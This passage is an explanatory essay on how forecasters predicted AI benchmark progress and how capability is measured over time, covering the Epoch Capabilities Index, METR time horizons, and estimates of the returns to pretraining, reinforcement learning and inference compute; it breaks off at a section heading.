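In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a researcher at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four benchmarks for the end of June in each of the next four years. One benchmark, MATH, was a set of competition problems with written answers that his group had released. The forecasters used the prediction platform Hypermind and competed for a prize pool of $5,000 for each benchmark.

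The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the forecasts were made. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. They had not expected a score above 50% until 2025. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. They had given scores this high very low probabilities on both tests. Progress on a video-recognition test was also somewhat faster than expected, but progress on recognising images altered to fool the model was slower.

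Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which may explain part of the miss on MMLU but doesn't explain the one on MATH. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, for a separate forecast of the MATH score in 2026. The group gave about a 75% chance that the 2026 score would be lower than the one actually reached in 2022.

The size of the miss was partly luck, though. The 50.3% came from Minerva, which Google published on the day the question closed. If the question had closed a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high.

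A year later the forecasts were more accurate. Steinhardt had made his own in July 2022, after seeing the first results. The best MATH score in June 2023, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU result, GPT-4's 86.4%, fell at the 66th. Forecasts on the public site Metaculus were about as accurate, but Hypermind's were again far too low on MMLU.

#### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and subject experts. The institute has published results for the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* The table shows the average probability that each group gave to the actual outcome of each of four AI questions.

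| Question | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the mathematical olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

An event with a probability of 2.3% should happen about once in 43 times, so the olympiad result alone can't prove that the superforecasters were badly calibrated. The other three questions make poor calibration more likely, because all the misses were in the same direction. But the four misses aren't independent, since anyone who underestimated progress in language models would have been too low on all of them.

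Across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as energy and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about some climate technologies. For example, the superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. So the errors on AI don't show that both groups always expected too little change.

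Individual participants in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

### The forecasts for 2025

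Forecasters predicted benchmark scores for 2025 much more accurately. In late 2024 the website AI Digest opened a survey about the year ahead. The 421 respondents were mostly its own readers and followers, and Epoch AI's analysis describes them as fairly junior and expecting rapid progress. Half thought that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues published a forecast based only on trends. They projected the rise in models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people pick the better of two anonymous answers, forward in time and used an S-shaped curve to convert the ratings into benchmark scores. The table compares their forecast for January 2026 with the survey's median forecast for the end of 2025. Where the table gives two starting scores, the second is from after OpenAI announced its reasoning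 model o3.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Trend forecast | Survey median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | – | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

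The survey was almost exactly right on FrontierMath and RE-Bench, seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified, and 20 points too low on Cybench. Epoch AI first called the survey's OSWorld forecast close, when the recorded result was 66.3%, but the corrected result makes it about 13 points too low. The trend forecast erred in the same direction on both benchmarks for which it used the best published results. Its RE-Bench figure is not fairly comparable because it assumed a simple set-up without special tools or extra inference compute.

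Pimpale and colleagues had tested their approach on 38 older models. When they predicted scores from release dates by way of Chatbot Arena ratings, the typical error on the best models was 9.5 points, compared with 19.7 when they started from training compute instead. Release dates may have worked better because they reflect improvements in methods as well as compute.

#### Revenue and risk

The survey's largest miss was on revenue. Its median forecast for the combined annual revenue run rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Even people who expected unusually fast technical progress underestimated revenue by almost half.

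Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure. The survey gave a combined run rate of $4.7 billion, which included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but Epoch AI puts the rate at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. If respondents multiplied the survey's figure, the median forecast implies growth by a factor of 3.4, while revenue grew by a factor of 4.8 from the later figure. In that case, the outdated figure and the low growth rate contributed about equally to the error. Many of the respondents who explained their forecasts had assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but even tripling the later figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

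The respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The answer fell within 87% of the ranges for SWE-bench Verified, 70% for Cybench and only 58% for revenue. The revenue forecasts were therefore overconfident as well as too low.

The forecasts were less accurate about society's response and dangerous abilities. The median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. Respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. Many had doubted that a model could give real help to people without expert training.

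### Why forecasters missed

The most visible mistake was anchoring, in which forecasters started from the latest score and didn't move far enough from it. FrontierMath provides a good test of this because o3's result arrived while people were still answering the survey, raising the latest score from 2% to 24%. This also raised the median forecast for a year later, from about 30% below the eventual result to about 10% above it.

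Some forecasters also made little use of trends. On Cybench, several argued that the tasks were hard but did not extrapolate from earlier scores. Others expected developers to hide good results because the results might alarm regulators. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents considered how scores on other tests had risen, and guessed that scores on this one would quickly approach their practical limit. Their forecasts were too high, but the error was much smaller than on Cybench, where the forecasts were too low.

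Trends were less help in 2021 because MATH was new and researchers had published only a few low scores on it. Minerva had extra training on mathematical text, wrote out its working, and took the most common answer from many attempts. The models tested earlier had not combined these methods, so predicting Minerva's result meant foreseeing the combination as well as the growth in model size. With so little evidence, a much wider range would have been sensible. Rapid progress on a new benchmark also had a precedent, as the best score on LAMBADA, which tests predicting a passage's last word, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year.

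Forecasters also missed some information that was available at the time. When the 2022 tournament began, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%. Minerva reached 50% at about that time, and many of them had evidently not taken it into account. They raised their forecasts later in the tournament.

### Sudden emergence or ordinary progress

Only a small part of this record looks like sudden emergence. Models score at chance on MMLU until their loss is low enough, but GPT-3 had passed that point in 2020, before Steinhardt's forecasters began. The forecasters misjudged how fast scores that were already rising would improve. On Cybench, the best model already solved 35% of the tasks when the survey for 2025 opened. Revenue has no such threshold, and forecasters still missed it by a wide margin.

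The strongest candidate for an unexpected ability is performance on MATH in 2022, when the record rose from 7% to 50%. Wei and colleagues found that prompting models to write out their working helped only at around 100 billion parameters, so experiments on small models would have given little warning that the technique would work. But the two records were obtained with different methods, so the rise doesn't show that ability jumped as models grew. Applying Minerva's methods to a series of smaller models might have shown that much of the improvement was gradual.

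The olympiad result is harder to classify because it came three years after the forecasts, from a kind of reasoning model that developers had not yet released in 2022. Each step towards these models may have been fairly predictable to someone who knew the previous one, but a forecaster in 2022 had to predict the whole sequence. The superforecasters, at 2.3%, made little allowance for methods that nobody had yet invented.

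## Measurements of frontier models over time

Forecasters in 2021 and 2022 mostly underestimated the progress of language models. By late 2024, several prominent people believed that progress had stalled. Researchers can check for a stall by tracking frontier models, the strongest available at each date, but many of the usual tests can falsely suggest a stall or a leap.

### The claim that progress had stalled

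The claim that returns to scale had levelled off spread in November 2024 with press reports about OpenAI's Orion model, which the Obsolete Newsletter, a publication on the AI industry, collected at the time. According to the technology site The Information, OpenAI employees found Orion better than earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and it might be no better at coding. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start a rival company, then told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. His statement carried weight because he had been perhaps the most influential advocate of scaling. The newsletter pointed out that it also served his interests, since his new company had far less money than its competitors.

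Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, wrote in March 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall", and argued in April 2024 that the models had reached diminishing returns. The newsletter concluded more narrowly that returns to pretraining were levelling off, but that OpenAI's new reasoning model, o1, might offer another way to improve.

Two releases in 2025 seemed to support the sceptics. OpenAI released Orion in February as GPT-4.5, to widespread disappointment. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the news site Transformer that he believed OpenAI had judged it worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. GPT-5 followed in August. Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* describes marginal benchmark gains over its predecessor and users who found it worse to talk to. It also quotes Yoshua Bengio,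 a pioneer of deep learning, who saw a "clear possibility" that progress would stall but considered it unlikely.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* sets out the main reply to the claim that GPT-5 shows the returns to scale levelling off. Each earlier GPT model had used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before, but Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less pretraining compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. GPT-5 therefore couldn't show what another hundredfold increase would achieve. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that such a run would have occupied about half of OpenAI's chips for three months, when the company also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, said that pretraining wasn't dead, but that developers had found easier gains in training models to reason.

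This explains why developers might have stopped enlarging their pretraining runs for a while, but it doesn't show that a much larger run would have been worthwhile. Outsiders can investigate the separate question of whether models as a whole stopped improving.

### Why one benchmark can show a plateau or a leap

Suppose a model's ability rises by seven points every six months on some ideal scale, and each test has a difficulty on the same scale. The share of questions the model gets right might then follow an S-shaped curve:

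score = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3 × (ability − difficulty)))

The table applies this to an old test with a difficulty of 133 and a new one with a difficulty of 161.

| Months | Ability | Score on old test | Score on new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 89% | 0.2% |
| 6 | 147 | 98.5% | 1.5% |
| 12 | 154 | 99.8% | 11% |
| 18 | 161 | almost 100% | 50% |
| 24 | 168 | almost 100% | 89% |

Researchers call a test saturated when the best models score close to the maximum. They then tend to build its replacement out of tasks that current models fail, so scores on the new test start near zero. Even if ability rises at a constant rate, someone who follows only the old test may see a plateau after six months, while someone who follows the new one may see very little progress for a year and then a leap. Models can go from low scores to near saturation quickly. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The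 Epoch Brief*, the best models took six months to go from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

#### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, took about 14 months to saturate. When it launched in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best score was about 5%. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. GPT-6 Astra, released by OpenAI in September, scored 97.6% on the corrected set and soon solved the last problem left unsolved by AI, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

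The two percentages come from different sets of problems, and some early failures may have been correct answers that a faulty answer key rejected. But errors in the key can explain only a small part of the rise. Even if 42% of the answers in the original Tier 4 key had been wrong, a model that could solve nearly all the problems would have scored above 50%.

A saturated test also can't measure further improvement. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in his weekly newsletter, *AI #196*, that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A model that can contribute to such a proof can score at most two or three points higher on FrontierMath Tier 4 than Astra first did.

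#### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation designs puzzles that people find easy and models find hard. Its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark consists of small interactive environments whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. According to the foundation's figures, the best frontier score was 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026, 30.2% in July with Claude Opus 5, and 62.7% in September with GPT-6 Astra.

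On the day it published the 62.7%, the foundation also reported a score of 99.9% for the same model. The scores differed because of the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and determines, for example, how the model keeps track of its earlier moves. The lower score came from a standard harness that the foundation uses to compare developers, and the higher one from a harness with memory-management features designed by OpenAI. A chart that ran from 0.5% to 99.9% would therefore make 37 points gained from better software look like part of six months of progress in the model. Even the rise on the standard harness is weak evidence of whether progress sped up, since a steadily improving model's score would also climb steeply once it reached the middle of the curve.

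### The Epoch Capabilities Index

With the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI tries to estimate the "ability" column of the table above from test scores. It uses at least four scores for each model, drawn from more than three dozen benchmarks, and statistically fits an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark to best reproduce all the scores. Models from 2023 and 2026 may share no tests, but they can still be compared through chains of overlapping tests. When one benchmark saturates, harder ones still separate the leading models.

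The scale has arbitrary units and no maximum. Epoch AI set the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The table lists selected scores from Epoch AI, with the last two from more recent publications.

| Model | Release | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 |
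| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 to 169 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

Scores shift a little when Epoch AI adds results or changes its method. GPT-4 was listed at 125.8 in an earlier edition, and Astra has been listed at 166, 167 and 169. A difference of one or two points between models is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

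The best score on the index rose by only 0.3 points in the eleven months between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so sceptics such as Marcus, who wrote about diminishing returns in April 2024, had some basis for their claim. But by the time of the reports about Orion that November, OpenAI had already released o1-mini, which scored 136.6, more than ten points above GPT-4.

Epoch AI estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 afterwards. A later estimate is 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The size of the speed-up is unclear, because the earlier rate relies partly on very uncertain scores from before 2023, and the break comes straight after an unusually flat year. Epoch AI also checked three other measures and found a speed-up in two of them, but not in WeirdML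 V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Still, none of these figures shows a stall after 2024.

#### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 on the index

GPT-4.5 had the highest score of any non-reasoning model, about eight points higher than the GPT-4o version from three months earlier. It was disappointing mainly compared with o1, which had scored five points higher two months before.

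The index also allows a rough check on the complaint that Orion improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. In an earlier edition, Epoch AI scored InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3, at 104.6, GPT-4 at 125.8 and GPT-4.5 at 137.2. The first gain was 21 points and the second 11, so the complaint was right. But Gwern Branwen suggested that Orion might have received only ten times GPT-4's compute instead of the usual hundred. If so, a constant number of points per tenfold increase in compute would produce about half the earlier gain. The agreement may be partly luck, because InstructGPT's score is very uncertain and training methods also improved over the period.

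GPT-5 scored 2.5 points more than o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The usual rate of 14 points a year would give about 2.2 points in that time, so GPT-5 was on trend, even though its release revived talk that progress had hit a wall. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then beat the previous best model by 2.8 points, and Landymore reports that it restored some faith in the industry. The two gains were almost the same size, so the difference in reception must have had another cause, perhaps how much people had expected of a model called GPT-5. Frequent releases also make each gain look small. GPT-5 scored 24 points more than GPT-4, the last model before it to receive a new whole number.

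#### The newest scores

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 in November 2026. The best score would have been about 168 if it had risen by 14 points a year from Claude Fable 5 in June. They call the result notable but stress that it is one data point. Artificial Analysis, a company with its own index, also ranked Fable 5.2 first, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

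A single overall score can hide uneven abilities, but Epoch AI also calculates the index by subject. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee gives Astra a record 170 for mathematics but 164 for software, three points below Claude Fable 5.1. A different mix of benchmarks could therefore change the ranking of the leading models even if the models stayed the same.

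### Task length as a measure

The research organisation METR measures ability in units that are easier to interpret. It collects tasks, mostly in software, and records how long skilled people take to complete them. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the original tasks ranged from 66 single steps of 1 to 30 seconds to machine-learning problems on which experts could make progress in eight hours. METR then has a model attempt each task and fits a curve to its success rate:

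chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(H/t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. H is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. If H is 60 minutes and β is 0.6, the model completes 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks, and its success rate reaches 80% only on tasks of about 12 minutes or less. A one-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can replace an hour of someone's work, or that it works for an hour itself.

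In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), the journalist Timothy Lee gives the following estimates from METR.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

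METR's time horizon doubled about every six months from GPT-4 to o1, and about every three and a half months from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6. METR first estimated a doubling time of seven months, for models from 2019 to early 2025. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones, METR estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, though a later correction to its method lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, estimates growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicts slower growth once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of developers' compute and can no longer grow so fast.

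#### When the tasks run out

The latest time-horizon estimates are very uncertain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The doubling time since o1 would be nearly five months at the lower figure and about two months at the higher one. Lee therefore argues that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real.

The cause is a shortage of hard tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model completes and plenty that it fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection, so only a few failures were left to set an upper limit. In May 2026 METR gave Claude Mythos Preview a horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. If later models had also scored about 16 hours, the chart would have shown a plateau caused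 entirely by the test.

METR has since added much longer tasks. The update appeared in November 2026 as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review.

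#### Objections to the time horizon

Nathan Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the measure provides almost no substantive information. He objects that METR timed a small, unrepresentative group of people and that the tasks are unlike real work. METR acknowledged several differences from real work in the original study: a program can score every task, no task involves other people or agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize mistakes. Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care that went into the problems but rejects the premise that human working time is a good measure of difficulty for a machine. A payment-processing program that took experts nearly 24 hours may be difficult for a model for different reasons, or hardly difficult.

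These are good reasons not to read "12 hours" as a statement about jobs. They weaken the evidence of improvement less, because METR gave similar tasks to old and new models, and errors in the human times can't explain why newer models complete more of them.

### Claude Mythos Preview and larger pretraining runs

If larger pretraining runs still improve capabilities, a model much bigger than its predecessors should be noticeably more capable. Many people saw Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, as a test of this.

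Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, AECI, which includes internal tests, so its scores aren't comparable with Epoch AI's. According to its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's best models up to Opus 4.6 had gained about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that trend, equivalent to about five months of extra progress. Anthropic also estimated how much the rate of improvement had increased, but because one model provided most of the evidence, the estimate depended heavily on when it assumed the change began. The rate had risen 1.9-fold if the change began at Opus 4.5, and 4.3-fold if it began at Opus 4.6, two months before Mythos Preview.

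The evidence that Mythos Preview was larger is indirect. Leaked material described a new tier of models above Anthropic's Opus line, but Anthropic has published neither the parameter count nor the training compute, so figures such as 10 trillion parameters are speculation. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested that Anthropic enlarged or improved its pretraining, while the company attributed the gain to human research without giving details. The gain is consistent with renewed returns to pretraining, but better data, better methods and more reinforcement learning could also have contributed, and their effects can't be separated.

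#### Whether the faster pace lasted

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, and it was only one point above the old line. On the public index, the Opus models gained about 14 points a year between Opus 4.6 in February and Opus 5 in July, no faster than the industry as a whole since 2024. This fits a one-off step from a larger tier of models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at public models could make that case. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.)

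METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and published its report on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data included three internal models that Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, which is evidence against attributing the whole speed-up to bigger training runs.

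According to Luisa Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's researchers using AI in their work. She adds that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind this figure from the public report, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's did not speed up until late 2025. Each company sped up once, and the overall frontier did not speed up twice. Anthropic may therefore have got the same benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. Coding agents can't have caused the change at OpenAI, since they weren't yet good enough in 2024.

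Epoch AI's public scores support the timing of this account. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then by about 22 points a year up to Claude Fable 5. But the scores can't establish the cause, because a delayed benefit from reinforcement learning and growing help from AI would produce similar curves for a year. If the benefit came from a single change in training, Anthropic's rate of improvement should settle at its new level, whereas increasing help from AI could make it keep rising. Fable 5.2's result suggests a further rise in the rate, but it is only one model.

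### Progress on work that is hard to check

All these measures rely heavily on tasks with answers that a program can check. Developers can use the same kind of task for reinforcement learning, so models may improve fastest on what researchers find easiest to measure. METR tried to address this in its November update with tasks that require judgement. Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even so, METR rated the newer models as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below" it a year earlier.

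OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports its agents' estimated success rates on research tasks from its own staff. On tasks of two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to each month's pair of figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. This calculation from two points is crude, but both horizons are well below the six hours or so that METR had already estimated for GPT-5.2 in December 2025. They imply that the horizon doubles about every five months, which is slower than in METR's recent figures but far from a plateau.

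The technology writer Ramez Naam is more pessimistic in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He finds that the task length at which OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. Both findings can be true if agents now complete more of the long tasks while still failing many short ones. This might happen because agents are better at some kinds of work than others. OpenAI reports a success rate of 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

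In October, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, and concluded that they couldn't yet automate the organisation. It later repeated the exercise with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of these, not even the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard it expects of an employee. A pass-or-fail standard like this can hide gradual progress, as exact-match scores do.

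METR is testing how much faster people work with newer models, a measure with no pass mark. In its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5, released four months apart. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The study was a pilot with a single task whose result was easy to measure, so it can't show whether the newer model helps as much with work that depends on judgement.

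## What computing power and money buy in capability

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024. Even with gains this steady, the returns to compute can be diminishing steeply, because developers have been multiplying the compute behind each new model. If compute per model grows fivefold each year, from 1 unit to 5, 25 and then 125, the first 15-point gain takes 4 extra units and the third takes 100.

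### Points per tenfold increase in compute

A steadier way to express the return is the number of points that go with each tenfold increase in compute. With fivefold growth a year, this is

15 / log₁₀ 5 = 15 / 0.70 ≈ 21 points.

If pretraining compute grows fourfold a year, the rate Kim and colleagues cite, a tenfold increase in compute corresponds to 25 points. *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*, in the Hindustan Times, reports an Epoch AI estimate that the cost of training frontier language models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020. At that rate, a tenfold increase in spending corresponds to about 28 points.

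All these figures overstate the effect of compute, because training methods and data improved over the same years. If, for illustration, better methods made training compute three times as effective each year, a fivefold increase in compute over a year would have the effect of a fifteenfold increase. The estimated return would then fall to about 13 points per tenfold increase, and compute would account for only 9 of the 15 points gained each year.

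OpenAI's 2025 releases show that the simple calculation can mislead. GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less pretraining compute for it. A line drawn through those two models alone would imply that reducing pretraining compute improves a model.

Outsiders can't do even the simple calculation for most of the leading models of 2026, because their developers don't publish the training compute. Analysts can sometimes estimate a company's total spending on compute, which is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But that total doesn't show how much compute went into any one model.

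### Compute spent on experiments

Compute and methods are also hard to separate, because researchers use a great deal of compute to find better methods. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that companies spend less than half of their R&D compute budget on final training runs, the ones that produce released models. The rest goes on trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that are never released.

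| Company | Spending on research compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

The Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of their final runs from the number of operations in each run, the speed of the chips, the fraction of that speed achieved in training, and the hourly price of renting a chip. Several of these inputs are uncertain. The share of MiniMax's research spending that went to final runs depends heavily on one video model, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without MiniMax's video models, the share would be about 12%.

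Developing a new frontier model costs more than its final training run, and for OpenAI in 2024 it cost about ten times as much. If that ratio stayed constant, both costs would grow at the same rate, and the number of points gained per tenfold increase in spending would be the same whichever cost was used. But if finding the next improvement takes a growing share of the budget, a calculation based on final runs overstates the returns.

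A company that follows the leaders might avoid some of this cost by copying what already works. Denain and Wu expected such companies to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits this expectation but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to show whether it holds generally.

### What reasoning models gained from longer answers

Since late 2024, developers have also scaled up reinforcement learning (RL) and inference. To separate their effects, Toby Ord compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the model he assumes Anthropic built it from, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He first estimated how much better the reasoning model would do if its answers were as long as the older model's, then measured how much more it gained from writing longer ones.

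| Benchmark | Points gained at the same answer length | Further points from longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 9 | 15 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 |

Longer answers account for 63% to 92% of the improvement. On MATH, the answers were up to 30 times as long, and users pay for every token.

The effects of RL and longer answers are harder to separate than they appear in the table, because RL taught the model to make good use of a long answer. The older model might have gained little from simply writing more. Using the same data, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI attributed about half the benefit to RL and half to longer reasoning. They attributed the reasoning model's improvement with its thinking mode off to RL, although in that mode it still wrote about twice as much as the older model.

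The comparison also doesn't measure the effect of pretraining, which Ord assumes was the same for both models. Nobody outside the companies has the data to divide a 2026 model's gains among pretraining, RL and inference. The best recent evidence on pretraining is still Claude Mythos Preview. Its jump above Anthropic's earlier trend is consistent with a larger pretraining run but could have other causes.

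### Ord's estimate of the returns to reinforcement learning

Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that extra compute improves performance much less when it is used for reinforcement learning (RL) than when it is used for longer answers. He starts with two charts that OpenAI published with o1 in 2024, showing the model's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition. One plots accuracy against the compute used for RL training, and the other against the compute used to answer. Both use a logarithmic compute axis that covers roughly a hundredfold increase. Over that range, accuracy rose from about 33% to 66% with more RL training and from about 20% to 80% with more compute used to answer.

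Ord reads the line for RL compute as half as steep as the line for inference compute. Because compute is plotted on a logarithmic axis, the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in RL compute. Going from 20% to 80% takes two tenfold increases in inference compute, or 100 times as much, so it should take four in RL compute, or 10,000 times as much.

The exact number is sensitive to small differences in reading the charts. If 100 times the RL compute adds 33 points, adding 60 points takes about 4,300 times the compute. OpenAI's later chart for o3, the successor to o1, shows accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. At that rate, adding 60 points takes about 7,400 times the compute. On either estimate, the same gain takes a larger multiple of RL compute than of inference compute.

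Ord then checked the pattern against comparisons between models. OpenAI trained o3 with about ten times as much RL compute as o1, and o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on tests of software and science. That would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute, but Ord is inferring the increase from the pattern he wants to check. GPT-5 may also have benefited from other changes.

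Ord also makes a rougher estimate of what it would take to match the hundredfold increase in pretraining compute that separated the early GPT generations. Previous research suggests it would take about 1,000 times more inference compute, which by Ord's exchange rate is equivalent to about a million times more RL compute.

#### Why RL was cheap at first

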